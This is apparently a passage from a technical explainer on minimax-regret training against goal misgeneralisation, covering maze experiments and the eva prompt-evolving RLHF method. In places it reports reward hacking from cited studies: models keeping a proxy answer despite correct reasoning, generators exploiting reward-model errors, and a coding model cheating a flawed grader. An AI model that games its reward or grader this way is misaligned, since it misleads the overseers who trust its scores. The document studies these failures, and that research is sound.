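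**Theorem 2.** If a solver's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are.

For example, suppose 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes are distinguishing, so α = 0.01 and β = 0.9. Also suppose that every maze is solvable, reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and ε = 0.01.

| Solver | Average in training | Average in deployment | Largest regret |
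|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, succeeding 99% of the time in every maze | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two solvers have the same average reward in training, so training on that average does not favour the second, but their largest regrets differ by a factor of 100.

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a solver like the one in the first row. The solver does as well as possible on non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

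For Theorem 2, a solver that observes the whole level can use the best policy for each one, so the minimax regret is zero. A solver whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every level. By the first section's bound, its average shortfall in deployment is then at most ε for any target distribution. This argument does not involve the proxy goal, so the developer does not need to know what that goal is or which levels would expose it.

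Conversely, a solver within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels must be within ε of minimax regret, because one of those distributions consists entirely of the solver's worst level. But a developer concerned about one particular shift may find that another method is enough.

The theorems use the same ε for two kinds of error, though one may be harder to reduce to ε than the other. If the average regret in training is ε, the average regret on the distinguishing training levels is at most ε/α. With α = 0.01, reducing the overall average to 0.0001 would bring the average on those levels to 0.01 or less. Training on average reward can therefore produce the right goal if it is precise enough, but it must be more precise when distinguishing levels are rarer.

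Theorem 1 also shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that training will produce it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents learn. They trained agents to find an object with a fixed shape and colour in a maze, then gave them mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour. When they trained an agent on one object and then another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. The risk in practice therefore depends on which features a network learns easily and what it learned earlier.

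### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 depends on three main assumptions:

- The generator can produce distinguishing levels, although it does not have to recognise them as such.
- The reward is correct on those levels. A reward function that gave the mouse credit for reaching an empty corner would teach the wrong goal, whatever the training method.
- The solver observes everything about the level that affects what it should do.

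If the generator is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion. Suppose the average regret of the generator's levels is within δ of the highest possible against the current solver, and the solver is within ε of its best response to those levels. The shortfall in deployment is then at most ε + δ. With a corner-seeking mouse and a generator that can't move the cheese, the generator finds no regret, although the largest regret is 1. So δ is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

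If the solver observes only part of the level, the shortfall is at most ε + g, where

g = (smallest achievable largest regret) − (smallest achievable average regret in deployment).

In the previous section's T-maze example, the first term is 1. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, the second term is 0, so g = 1. Failing every ordinary maze gives a regret of only 0.9, so the bound allows it. The paper suggests that a refinement of minimax regret like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed could fix this.

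### Three grid worlds

The experiments use 13 by 13 grids in which about a quarter of the squares are walls. The solver receives the whole grid as input, so hidden information causes no irreducible regret. In each world, most training levels are approximately non-distinguishing, and the test levels are mostly distinguishing.

| World | Most training levels | Test levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
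| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake |

In Keys and Chests, the solver earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good habit when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

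The researchers compared random training with robust PLR, which stores and replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. In the main experiments, ACCEL could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but not move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests. It could therefore make new versions of a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one. α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines.

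With random training, agents learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough for random training to succeed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with less.

ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust method. It learned the right goal in all three worlds at every positive α tested, including 0.00001. In the two cheese worlds, a run of random training at that α includes about 1.6 million mazes, only about 16 of them distinguishing, by a rough calculation from the training settings. Random training uses each distinguishing maze once, whereas ACCEL can store them and fill its store with edited copies.

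The researchers checked that the failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and not from a lack of skill. The failing solvers did well on ordinary levels, and on the test levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, random training gradually stopped failing after more than 200 million steps, which fits the calculation with ε/α. At lower values of α, even 1,500 million steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step because they also had to score levels, but this added much less time than the longer runs of random training did.

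The results in Cheese on a Dish also depend on how many times the solver's input lists the position of the dish. The researchers listed it six times, and the position of the cheese only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they listed the dish's position only once, all the methods were fairly robust, even at small α. Repeating it made random training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

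In another experiment, the distinguishing mazes in training had the cheese only in a region near the corner, while the test mazes could have it anywhere. Agents trained on randomly sampled mazes did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods chose distinguishing mazes more often than random sampling would, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese anywhere. That success does not follow from Theorem 2, which covers only levels the generator can choose.

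None of the methods fully achieved minimax regret. The scores are averages over random test levels, whereas the theorem limits the largest regret. When the researchers kept one maze fixed and moved only the cheese, they found "blind spots", squares where solvers that otherwise did well missed the cheese.

Training against a generator that minimises reward did not help either. For most values of α in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of that generator's stored mazes, compared with 18% or less of random mazes. The resulting solvers did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

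### Exact and sampled comparators

The researchers estimated regret as one of two comparators minus the solver's average score in its latest attempts at a level. The exact comparator is the best attainable score, which a program calculates from the level's layout. In the cheese worlds, the program finds the shortest route to the cheese. If that route has d steps, the best attainable score is 0.999 to the power d − 1, because later rewards count slightly less. In Keys and Chests, the program tries 21,600 orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests.

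The sampled comparator is the solver's highest score so far on the level, as in maximum Monte Carlo. Computing it requires no knowledge of the game, but it gives a low estimate of regret on levels where the solver has always done badly, as a weak antagonist does in PAIRED.

In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL with the sampled comparator do worse than random training, although ACCEL with the exact comparator succeeded. In levels with only three chests, the solver seldom opens them all quickly by luck, so the highest score so far stays low. Lucky attempts are more common in levels with ten chests.

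The following hypothetical scores show the effect.

| Level | Best attainable | Highest so far | Latest average | True regret | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The level with ten keys has more than three times the true regret of the other but only half the estimated regret, so the generator prefers the wrong level. In the experiment, ACCEL with the sampled comparator did not select distinguishing levels more often than random sampling. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made this problem worse than in robust PLR. This is likely because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly prefers, which fill up its store.

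These experiments are direct evidence that the comparator matters, because only the calculation of the best attainable score changed, while the solver, the reward and the way of editing levels stayed the same.

### When training contains no distinguishing levels

At α = 0, robust PLR and the main version of ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to store, and they learned the wrong goal. In a further experiment, ACCEL could change the levels more freely, by moving the cheese and dish to random squares or switching whether keys or chests were scarce. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either comparator, and could learn the right goal.

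The comparison with random training is less fair here, because a programmer who can write an edit that moves the cheese could also add such mazes to the random generator. The experiment mainly confirms that the generator must be able to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Regret is still useful when such levels are possible but rare, or when nobody knows which of many possible changes would expose the wrong goal.

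Much of ACCEL's success at low α came from making many variants of the few distinguishing levels it found. Two restricted versions of ACCEL support this explanation. In the first, every edit reset the level to a distinguishing one with probability α and to an ordinary one otherwise, so ACCEL could not easily copy rare levels. This version did worse than the main one. The second sometimes skipped the reset, and it performed between the other two.

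### From mazes to language models

Researchers do not appear to have tested minimax regret as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation in language models, but the failure is easy to produce. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. This amounts to α = 0, since solving the problem and choosing A earn the same reward on every question.

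They then tested the models on questions with the options in random order. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and answered about 26% of the questions correctly. After training on shuffled options, it answered about 67% correctly. Some larger Qwen models remained accurate despite the biased training. Others worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but still chose A, so they could still solve the questions but no longer had the goal of answering correctly.

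Further training on shuffled options repaired the damage unevenly. When Mishra and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 50 questions from other subjects, it still chose A about 84% of the time in two runs. Including distinguishing questions from the start is therefore safer than relying on correcting the goal later.

The assumptions of Theorem 2 would be easy to meet in this setting. A generator could reorder the options, an answer key would supply the correct reward, and the model would see the whole question. The choice of comparator would still matter. If a model chooses A 99% of the time, eight sampled answers will include another option only about 8% of the time. Regret estimated from a sampled comparator would therefore usually be zero on a question whose answer is C, even if the model could solve it. A score of 1 from the answer key is a better comparator, as long as the question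 is within the model's ability.

Open-ended prompts are harder in all three respects. First, the generator has to reach prompts that separate the goals, because good results on one type of prompt may not carry over to another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built small language models in which training on some types of question reduced accuracy on other types to zero.

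Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest a way to check for gaps in coverage. In their example, a self-driving system that learns to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. They propose writing many separate requirements, each with its own data and pass mark, and testing the system on requirements it did not train on. Unlike a regret-based generator, this approach relies on people to write the requirements. It could still reveal that a generator had missed an important type of prompt, if the held-out requirements included that type. The check can take a lot of work, since their simplest method needs about 3,500 newly sampled requirements to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it estimates the gap between training and held-out requirements to within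 0.1.

Second, the reward has to be correct on the prompts that separate the goals. Suppose the true goal is to give accurate advice and the proxy goal is to agree with the user. The two differ only when the user is mistaken. If the reward model learned from people who preferred agreement, it scores the agreeable answer highest even on prompts where the user is mistaken. The agreeable solver then has no measured regret on those prompts, so the generator is not rewarded for choosing them. Computing regret exactly would not fix this, because the regret would still be calculated from the wrong reward.

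Third, a prompt often leaves out what the user wants, as with the request to summarise a contract, so the weaker bound for partial observation applies.

Even a correct bound on regret does not show whether a mistake is harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparing a system with the best attainable result cannot separate a merely imperfect outcome from a damaging one. They propose also comparing it with the outcome without the system. Suppose the best attainable score is 1 and the solver scores 0.7, so its regret is 0.3. The solver has helped if the score without it would have been 0.2, but has done harm if that score would have been 0.9. This difference does not arise in Cheese in the Corner, because a mouse that goes to an empty corner scores zero, the same as one that never moves.

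## Eva's objective: from open-ended preferences to minimax regret

*Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies minimax regret to the preference training of language models through eva, the prompt-rewriting method mentioned in the first section. The goal is a solver that satisfies human preferences on any prompt, but nobody can optimise for this directly, so eva uses a minimax-regret game as a proxy. The game limits how far the solver can fall short of the goal, but it ignores how common or important each prompt is. The shortfall is also measured by the reward model's scores, which may differ from what people prefer.

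### From fixed prompts to open-ended RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses a fixed collection of prompts. In the first section's notation, it looks for the solver π that maximises

average of V(π, x) over the prompts x in the collection,

where V(π, x) is the average reward of the solver's responses to x, minus the drift penalty β × KL(π, π₀ on x).

Ye and colleagues argue that a solver trained on a fixed collection of prompts may do badly, or exploit the reward model, on kinds of instruction that the collection underrepresents. Fixed collections are also wasteful, because a prompt the solver has mastered takes as much compute to train on as a useful one.

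They therefore let training choose the prompts too. A generator draws prompts from a distribution λ, and an idealised distribution D covers every task that people might bring. The 2024 version of the paper defines "open-ended RLHF" as choosing λ and π together to maximise

average of r(x, y) over λ and π − β × KL(λ × π, D × π₀).

Here λ × π is the joint distribution of prompts and responses in training, and D × π₀ is the joint distribution that would result if the starting model answered real-world prompts. The KL divergence between two joint distributions splits into a part for the prompts and a part for the responses, so the objective equals

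average of V(π, x) over λ − β × KL(λ, D).

If λ is fixed, the last term is constant and the problem reduces to ordinary RLHF. If λ can change, the term penalises the generator for moving away from D. But nobody can compute this penalty, because nobody can list all the prompts in D.

Even if D were known, this objective would make the generator favour prompts on which the solver already scores well, because the λ that maximises it for a given solver is proportional to D(x) × exp(V(π, x)/β). Solver A in the first section's example scores 1.0 on an easy prompt, 0.3 on a hard one and 0 on an impossible one. If the three are equally common in D and β is 0.1, the easy prompt makes up 99.9% of A's training, although A has nothing left to learn from it. The formula also depends on comparing scores between prompts, and a reward model fitted to comparisons within each prompt gives no basis for doing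 so.

### Replacing the unknown target with regret

Ye and colleagues say they do not optimise this objective directly because D is unknown and training both players at the same time with gradient updates tends to be unstable. They use a three-step procedure instead.

1. The players take turns. While the solver trains, λ stays fixed, so the unknown-target term is a constant and the solver can ignore it.
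2. On the generator's turn, regret takes the place of the unknown-target term. The generator looks for the λ that maximises the average of M(x) − V(π, x), where M(x) is the best attainable score on prompt x.
3. The solver minimises the same quantity. M(x) doesn't depend on the solver, so for a fixed λ this is the same as maximising the average of V(π, x).

The solver's turn is therefore ordinary preference training on a new set of prompts, so developers can use any existing algorithm for it. Only the generator needs an estimate of M(x). The paper writes regret with the opposite sign, as the solver's reward minus the optimal policy's, although it describes the solver as minimising the gap. The formulas here keep regret positive.

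The second step is a design choice, because the open-ended objective doesn't imply it. It reverses the generator's preferences. With solver A, the generator goes from choosing the easy prompt 99.9% of the time to always choosing the hard one. The two objectives can also rank solvers differently. With the same β, equally common prompts, and the best λ for each solver, the open-ended objective is 0.89 for solver A and 0.61 for solver B, but B is better under minimax regret.

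The paper's case for regret is based instead on the known weaknesses of random and reward-minimising generators, and on the equilibrium theorem of Dennis and colleagues. These are good reasons to use the minimax regret game, but they don't show how its solution relates to the original goal.

### In what sense the game approximates the ideal

If developers knew D, they could maximize the average of V(π, x) over D. Whatever D is, a solver whose largest regret is v falls short of the best attainable average by at most v, by the bound in the first section. Minimax regret picks the solver with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

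The bound covers only the prompts the generator can reach. Eva's generator rewrites existing prompts one at a time, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the diversity of the prompts. They leave it to future work to reward the generator for exploring new kinds of prompt.

Within the reachable set, the rule does not account for how often people send each prompt or how much a bad answer matters. The table compares three hypothetical solvers. The importance weights reflect a judgement that a given loss of quality matters 20 times as much in an answer about medication as in the other two kinds.

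| Regret | Everyday-focused solver | Medicine-focused solver | Even solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing (95% of use, weight 1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Medication questions (4% of use, weight 20) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Verse puzzles (1% of use, weight 1) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Largest regret | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average over use | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Average weighted by importance | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.300 |

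Minimax regret picks the even solver because of verse puzzles, which make up 1% of use and matter little. That solver has by far the highest average regret, while each of the other two is best by one of the averages.

### The case for averaging

A developer who knows the target distribution has little reason to prepare for the worst one. Ye and colleagues note that the generator could then match the target directly by minimising an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes KL divergence. A company with millions of logged conversations can come close to this by training on a sample of them.

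Logs record what people asked an earlier model, but people ask for different things as models improve. Training on a sample of the logs may also be slow, because the solver may have already mastered most of the prompts. In that case, regret can still help to choose the practice prompts, while the solver's average performance on the logs measures success. This use of regret doesn't depend on the worst-case argument.

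Developers can also compromise between the average and the worst case. Suppose they assume that no kind of prompt will become more than k times as common as it is in their logs. The largest possible shortfall is then the solver's average regret over the 1/k of logged use where its regret is highest. With k = 1 this is the average over all logged use, and as k grows it approaches the largest regret on any logged prompt. With k = 10, the figures for the solvers in the table are 0.185, 0.170 and 0.300, so the medicine-focused solver ranks first.

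To weight prompts by importance, someone must decide, for example, how much worse a bad answer about medication is than a bad poem. Minimax regret avoids that decision only by treating an equal drop in reward as equally serious on every prompt. Its generator could also use weights, with a reward of w(x) × R(π, x) for prompt x. Impossible prompts would still give the generator no reward, and if the largest weighted regret were v, regret on each prompt would be at most v/w(x). If v were 2 and medication questions had a weight of 20, regret on those questions could not exceed 0.1.

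### What a local equilibrium promises

Remark 1 in the paper restates the theorem of Dennis and colleagues that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the solver follows a minimax-regret strategy. The 2025 revision refers to a local equilibrium and cites Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan's *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019). A local Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by making a small change alone, though a large change might still help.

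Such a point may not exist when each player must commit to a single strategy. Jin and colleagues give the example of the payoff sin(x + y), where one player picks x to lower it and the other picks y to raise it. Wherever the slope is zero, the payoff is at a peak, which the first player can lower by changing x, or at a trough, which the second can raise by changing y.

They argue that the order of play matters in such games and define a local minimax point for games in which the solver moves first and the generator responds. At such a point, the generator cannot gain by a small change, and the solver cannot lower the payoff by a small change if the generator then makes its best nearby response. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but a game may have neither.

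The true minimax solution always exists if the payoff is continuous and both strategy sets are compact, but gradient training may be unable to stay at it. With the payoff 0.2xy − cos(y), for y in a bounded range around zero, the first player's best choice is x = 0, and the second player's best responses are π and −π. If the second player picks π, the first can gain by lowering x slightly. The second player then does better with −π, so the first player raises x again.

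What a local equilibrium guarantees in a prompt game depends on the type of generator. Suppose the generator sets the probabilities of prompts on a fixed list. Its average regret is linear in those probabilities, so if no small shift of probability raises the average, no large shift can. The generator must then be choosing only prompts with the highest regret on the list, and that regret, v, limits the solver's shortfall for every target distribution over the list. But the solver is only locally optimal. A very different network might have a much lower maximum regret, as in the mazes where the agents never learned to use keys, so v may be far above the smallest achievable value.

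If the generator is a neural network, v may not be the solver's largest regret. The solver could have higher regret on a kind of prompt that the network currently never generates, and small changes to the network's weights might never lead it to generate such prompts.

Eva's generator selects and rewrites prompts without gradients, so another result by Jin and colleagues fits it better. In each round of their algorithm, a search finds a generator move whose payoff is within ε of the best, and the solver then takes one gradient step. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient of a smoothed worst-case payoff is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√T and a term proportional to ε. More training shrinks only the first term, so it can't make up for a search that keeps missing the worst prompts. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may prevent an exact equilibrium, and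 they rely on experiments as evidence of robustness.

### The drift penalty and the comparator

On the solver's turn, the drift penalty works as in ordinary RLHF. On the generator's turn, the comparator has to include the same penalty, but the paper is inconsistent about this. One formula compares the solver with the highest reward of any single response. Another compares it with the policy that is optimal under the penalty, which is the starting model reweighted towards high-reward responses, but takes the difference between their average rewards without the penalty.

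For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the starting model might give each half the time. If β is 1, the tilted model gives the better response 73% of the time.

| How regret is calculated | Solver that always gives the better response | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|
| Against the best single response, without the penalty | 0 | 0.27 |
| Against the tilted model, without the penalty | −0.27 | 0 |
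| Against the tilted model, with the penalty on both | 0.31 | 0 |

Only the last calculation matches the solver's objective, under which the tilted model is optimal and the other solver has drifted too far. The first gives the tilted model a regret that training with the penalty will never remove, so a generator could keep choosing prompts where the penalty limits the solver. The second can be negative, so a low value might mean that the solver is close to the optimum or has drifted past it.

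The difference is usually small when β is small. With β = 0.05, the tilted model in the example almost always gives the better response, unless the starting model hardly ever gives it. If the starting model gives it once in a billion attempts, the tilted model gives it about a third of the time.

The open-ended objective also penalised drift in the prompts through KL(λ, D). The regret game drops this penalty, so a bizarre prompt that nobody would send counts as much as a real one if the solver could improve its answer. Eva compensates informally by starting from human prompts and instructing the rewriter to write like a real user.

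### When the reward model is wrong

Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle, a perfect source of people's preferences. A real reward model makes mistakes. As the first section explained, if its score for every response is within d of the true score, then

true regret ≤ measured regret + 2d.

The limit can be reached. For example, the solver's response and the best response could both have a measured score of 0.7, while the solver's true score is 0.6 and the best response's is 0.8. Then d is 0.1, measured regret is zero and true regret is 0.2.

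If the reward model's scores are off by at most d, a solver whose largest measured regret is v has a true shortfall of at most v + 2d for any target distribution over the reachable prompts. But nobody knows a useful value of d that holds for every response to every prompt a generator might write. A generator that searches for high regret will also find the prompts where the reward model is most wrong.

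For example, suppose the solver already gives the best response to every prompt, with a true score of 0.8. The reward model is accurate except on one prompt in 10,000, where it scores an empty but neatly formatted reply at 0.9 instead of 0.4. These prompts have a measured regret of 0.1 and all others have zero, so a generator that can find them will choose only those. The solver then learns to give the empty reply. Its largest measured regret falls from 0.1 to 0, while its largest true regret rises from 0 to 0.4. If the training prompts were sampled at random, only one in 10,000 would reward the empty reply.

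Errors in the reward model can also hide real regret, as with the agreeable answers in the previous section.

Rare reward model errors matter much less for a guarantee about average performance than for a minimax regret guarantee. A developer who trains on a known target distribution needs the reward model to be accurate on average over that distribution, while minimax regret requires it to be accurate on every prompt the generator can produce.

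### Evidence on unfamiliar prompts

Reward models have this weakness even when the prompts are fixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises its score, but people's true satisfaction improves only for a while and then often declines. A generator adds a second optimiser, which searches over prompts.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, collects measurements of how reward models perform on unfamiliar text. In one experiment, a reward model was 72.3% accurate on prompts and responses like those in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones.

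These drops are modest, but two other findings in the survey matter more for regret. Reward models' scores vary much more on unfamiliar data. Because regret is a difference between scores, the wider spread makes unfamiliar prompts appear to have high regret even when the responses are equally good. According to the survey, reward models trained on mathematics problems of medium difficulty may also fail on harder ones. Many of eva's rewriting instructions make prompts harder by making them more complex.

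*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It therefore limited RLHF to prompts from the reward model's training data. The finding is good evidence of the danger, but the remedy is the opposite of eva's approach because it gives up the new prompts that open-ended training is meant to supply.

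*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) provides direct evidence about a prompt-writing player. An automatic evaluator rewarded a model for the prompts it wrote, and the model learned to exploit the evaluator's errors.

Developers also have few ways to check a reward model in advance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares nine tests of reward models, counting two parts of one benchmark separately. Only two of the nine, including RewardBench 2 itself, use human-written prompts that were not already public in earlier datasets.

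The drift penalty gives some protection against the reward model's mistakes, but it holds back real improvements just as much. Suppose the reward model scores one response 0.5 above all the others, and the starting model gives that response once in 10,000 attempts. The tilted model gives it 69% of the time with β = 0.05, but only about 0.1% of the time with β = 0.2. These figures are the same whether the response is really better or the reward model has overrated it.

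*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports this trade-off. A language model trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader cheated the grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger drift penalty reduced the cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from changing. Its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, so it missed most of the improvement training should have produced.

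### Retraining the reward model during the game

Ye and colleagues observed that eva's gains shrank over successive rounds. One explanation they suggest is that the new prompts no longer resembled the reward model's training data. They propose that future versions keep training the reward model alongside the two players.

*CoRe* (2026), a method for video generation, does something similar for responses. It attributes the main problem to a lack of data about the unfamiliar outputs that optimisation creates, so it keeps refitting the reward model to the video model's current samples. A prompt game would likewise need to keep refitting its reward model to the generator's current prompts.

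*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measured the benefit of repeated retraining in simulations that used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed, but progress levelled off after about three rounds and the gap never closed. Restarting the solver from the original model each round was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the solver could improve. No player in those experiments searched for prompts with high regret, so the remaining errors in the learned reward could matter more in a game like eva's.

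Some methods deliberately search for the reward model's mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) finds altered responses on which the model fails and adds them to its training data. A regret-seeking generator could also help correct the reward model. Before the solver trained on each selected prompt, people could compare its response with the highest-scoring alternative to check whether the regret was real. The solver would then train on the prompts with real regret, and the reward model would train on corrections of its mistakes.

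New judgements should come from outside the game. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that updating the evaluator and the solver together helps keep the evaluator accurate as the solver changes, but warns that two models that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. In the example with the empty reply, a reward model retrained on its own scores would keep preferring that reply. Measured regret would stay at zero, and nothing would lead the generator back to the prompt.

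## Eva's algorithm and results on Gemma-2-9B

To implement the minimax-regret game, Eva scores several of the solver's responses to each prompt and uses the gap between the scores as an estimate of regret. A language model rewrites the prompts with large gaps, and the solver trains on the new versions. One round of this raised the win rate of Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, from 51.6% to 60.1% on a test of difficult user requests. Weighting prompts by estimated regret accounted for 2.6 of the 8.5 points gained. The rest came from rewriting the prompts and the extra round of training.

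### The offline loop

*Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper, describes two forms of eva. The offline form prepares a set of prompts before each round of training, and the online form changes the prompts during training. In the main offline experiments, the solver trains once on 10,000 prompts before eva begins. Each round of eva then has five steps.

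1. The solver writes six responses to every prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program gives each prompt a weight equal to its highest score minus its lowest.
3. It draws a quarter of the prompts at random, favouring those with larger weights.
4. A language model rewrites each of these 2,500 prompts four times, starting each time from the latest version.
5. The program mixes rewritten prompts with originals in a ratio of four to one, and the solver trains on the mixture.

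The last step can use any preference-training method. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best and worst of the solver's responses to a prompt form a pair, y₊ and y₋, and training minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), π is the solver and π₀ a fixed reference model. The loss falls as the solver comes to favour the better response more strongly than the reference model does.

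The rewriting instructions come from EvolInstruct, an existing method. Some make the prompt harder by adding constraints or reasoning steps, and others move it to a new topic. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the original prompt is a request for a distributed transaction manager in C#. The first three rewrites keep this task but add requirements such as comments and unit tests. The fourth changes the task to producing a flowchart and Java code for managing small cloud services.

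The rewriting model receives the prompt but not the solver's responses or their scores, so it has no information about why the gap was large. Eva also trains on the new prompts without first checking that their gaps are large, whereas ACCEL checks its edited mazes. In a single offline round, eva therefore uses the regret estimate to choose which prompts to rewrite, but not to filter the results. The method relies on a rewritten prompt having about as much regret as the original, which is less certain when the topic changes.

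Eva also favors high-regret prompts less strongly than the theory's generator, which would choose only those with the highest regret. If half the prompts have a gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 0.6, sampling in proportion to the gap draws from the second half 75% of the time, so the average gap is 0.5. Uniform sampling would give 0.4, and choosing only the largest gaps would give 0.6.

### The online loop

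In online training, the solver learns from responses it has just written and changes with every batch of prompts. A gap measured at the start of a round would soon be out of date, so online eva measures gaps for each batch and keeps rewritten prompts in a buffer. Training has three phases.

- At first, every batch contains eight prompts from the original set. After each batch, the program selects the four with the highest estimated regret, and the rewriting model produces four new versions of each. These go into the buffer until it holds 3,200.
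- Once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer and half from the original set. The program favours buffered prompts with high estimated regret. It keeps adding new rewrites, and removes prompts after the solver has trained on them, along with the oldest ones.
- When the original prompts run out, every batch comes from the buffer. The rewriting model now makes two new versions of each of the four selected prompts, which replace the eight prompts just used.

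The online form estimates regret as the highest score minus the average score, while the offline form uses the highest minus the lowest. Ye and colleagues chose between them based on which gave better results.

Eva also departs from the theory by removing used prompts. A generator that maximised regret would repeat a prompt for as long as its regret stayed highest, which is how an ambiguous maze can take over training. In eva, a prompt whose scores always vary can't fill the buffer by itself, although the scores of its rewritten versions may always vary too.

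### Which model rewrote the prompts

The lay summary of *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes eva as letting a model create new prompts for its own training. In the technical appendix, however, Ye and colleagues list two default models for rewriting prompts: gemini-1.5-pro, a much larger Google model, and gemma-2-9b-it, the model they were training. They do not specify in their description of the settings which results used which model.

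If Gemma rewrote the prompts, it improved with help only from a reward model. If Gemini rewrote them, some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge of what makes a good exercise. Gemini would still have supplied only prompts, because the solver always trains on its own responses. Which model rewrote the prompts matters most for comparisons with human prompts, and less for comparisons between ways of selecting prompts, as long as the same model did the rewriting each time.

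For the online form, Ye and colleagues also tried generating several rewrites at a time and continuing from the best one, judged, for example, by a model that scores complexity and quality. This step selects prompts by a criterion other than regret, so it could improve results even if the regret estimate were useless.

### What the score gap measures

PAIRED estimated regret by comparing two separately trained solvers, whereas Eva compares responses from a single solver and uses the best one in a small sample as its comparator. Eva's estimate can be far from true regret, for example on a solvable prompt where success scores 1 and failure scores 0. If each of n independent responses succeeds with probability p, true regret is 1 − p.

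The expected gap between best and average is the same as PAIRED's estimate for two equally good solvers:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The estimate falls short of true regret by exactly (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that every response fails. The estimate is highest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is about 0.30 for six responses.

The gap between best and worst is 1 if the sample contains both a success and a failure, and 0 otherwise. All n responses succeed with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected gap is

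1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is highest at p = 0.5. With two responses, it equals 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability. The table gives both estimates for six responses.

| Success rate p | True regret | Best minus average (online) | Best minus worst (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
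| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

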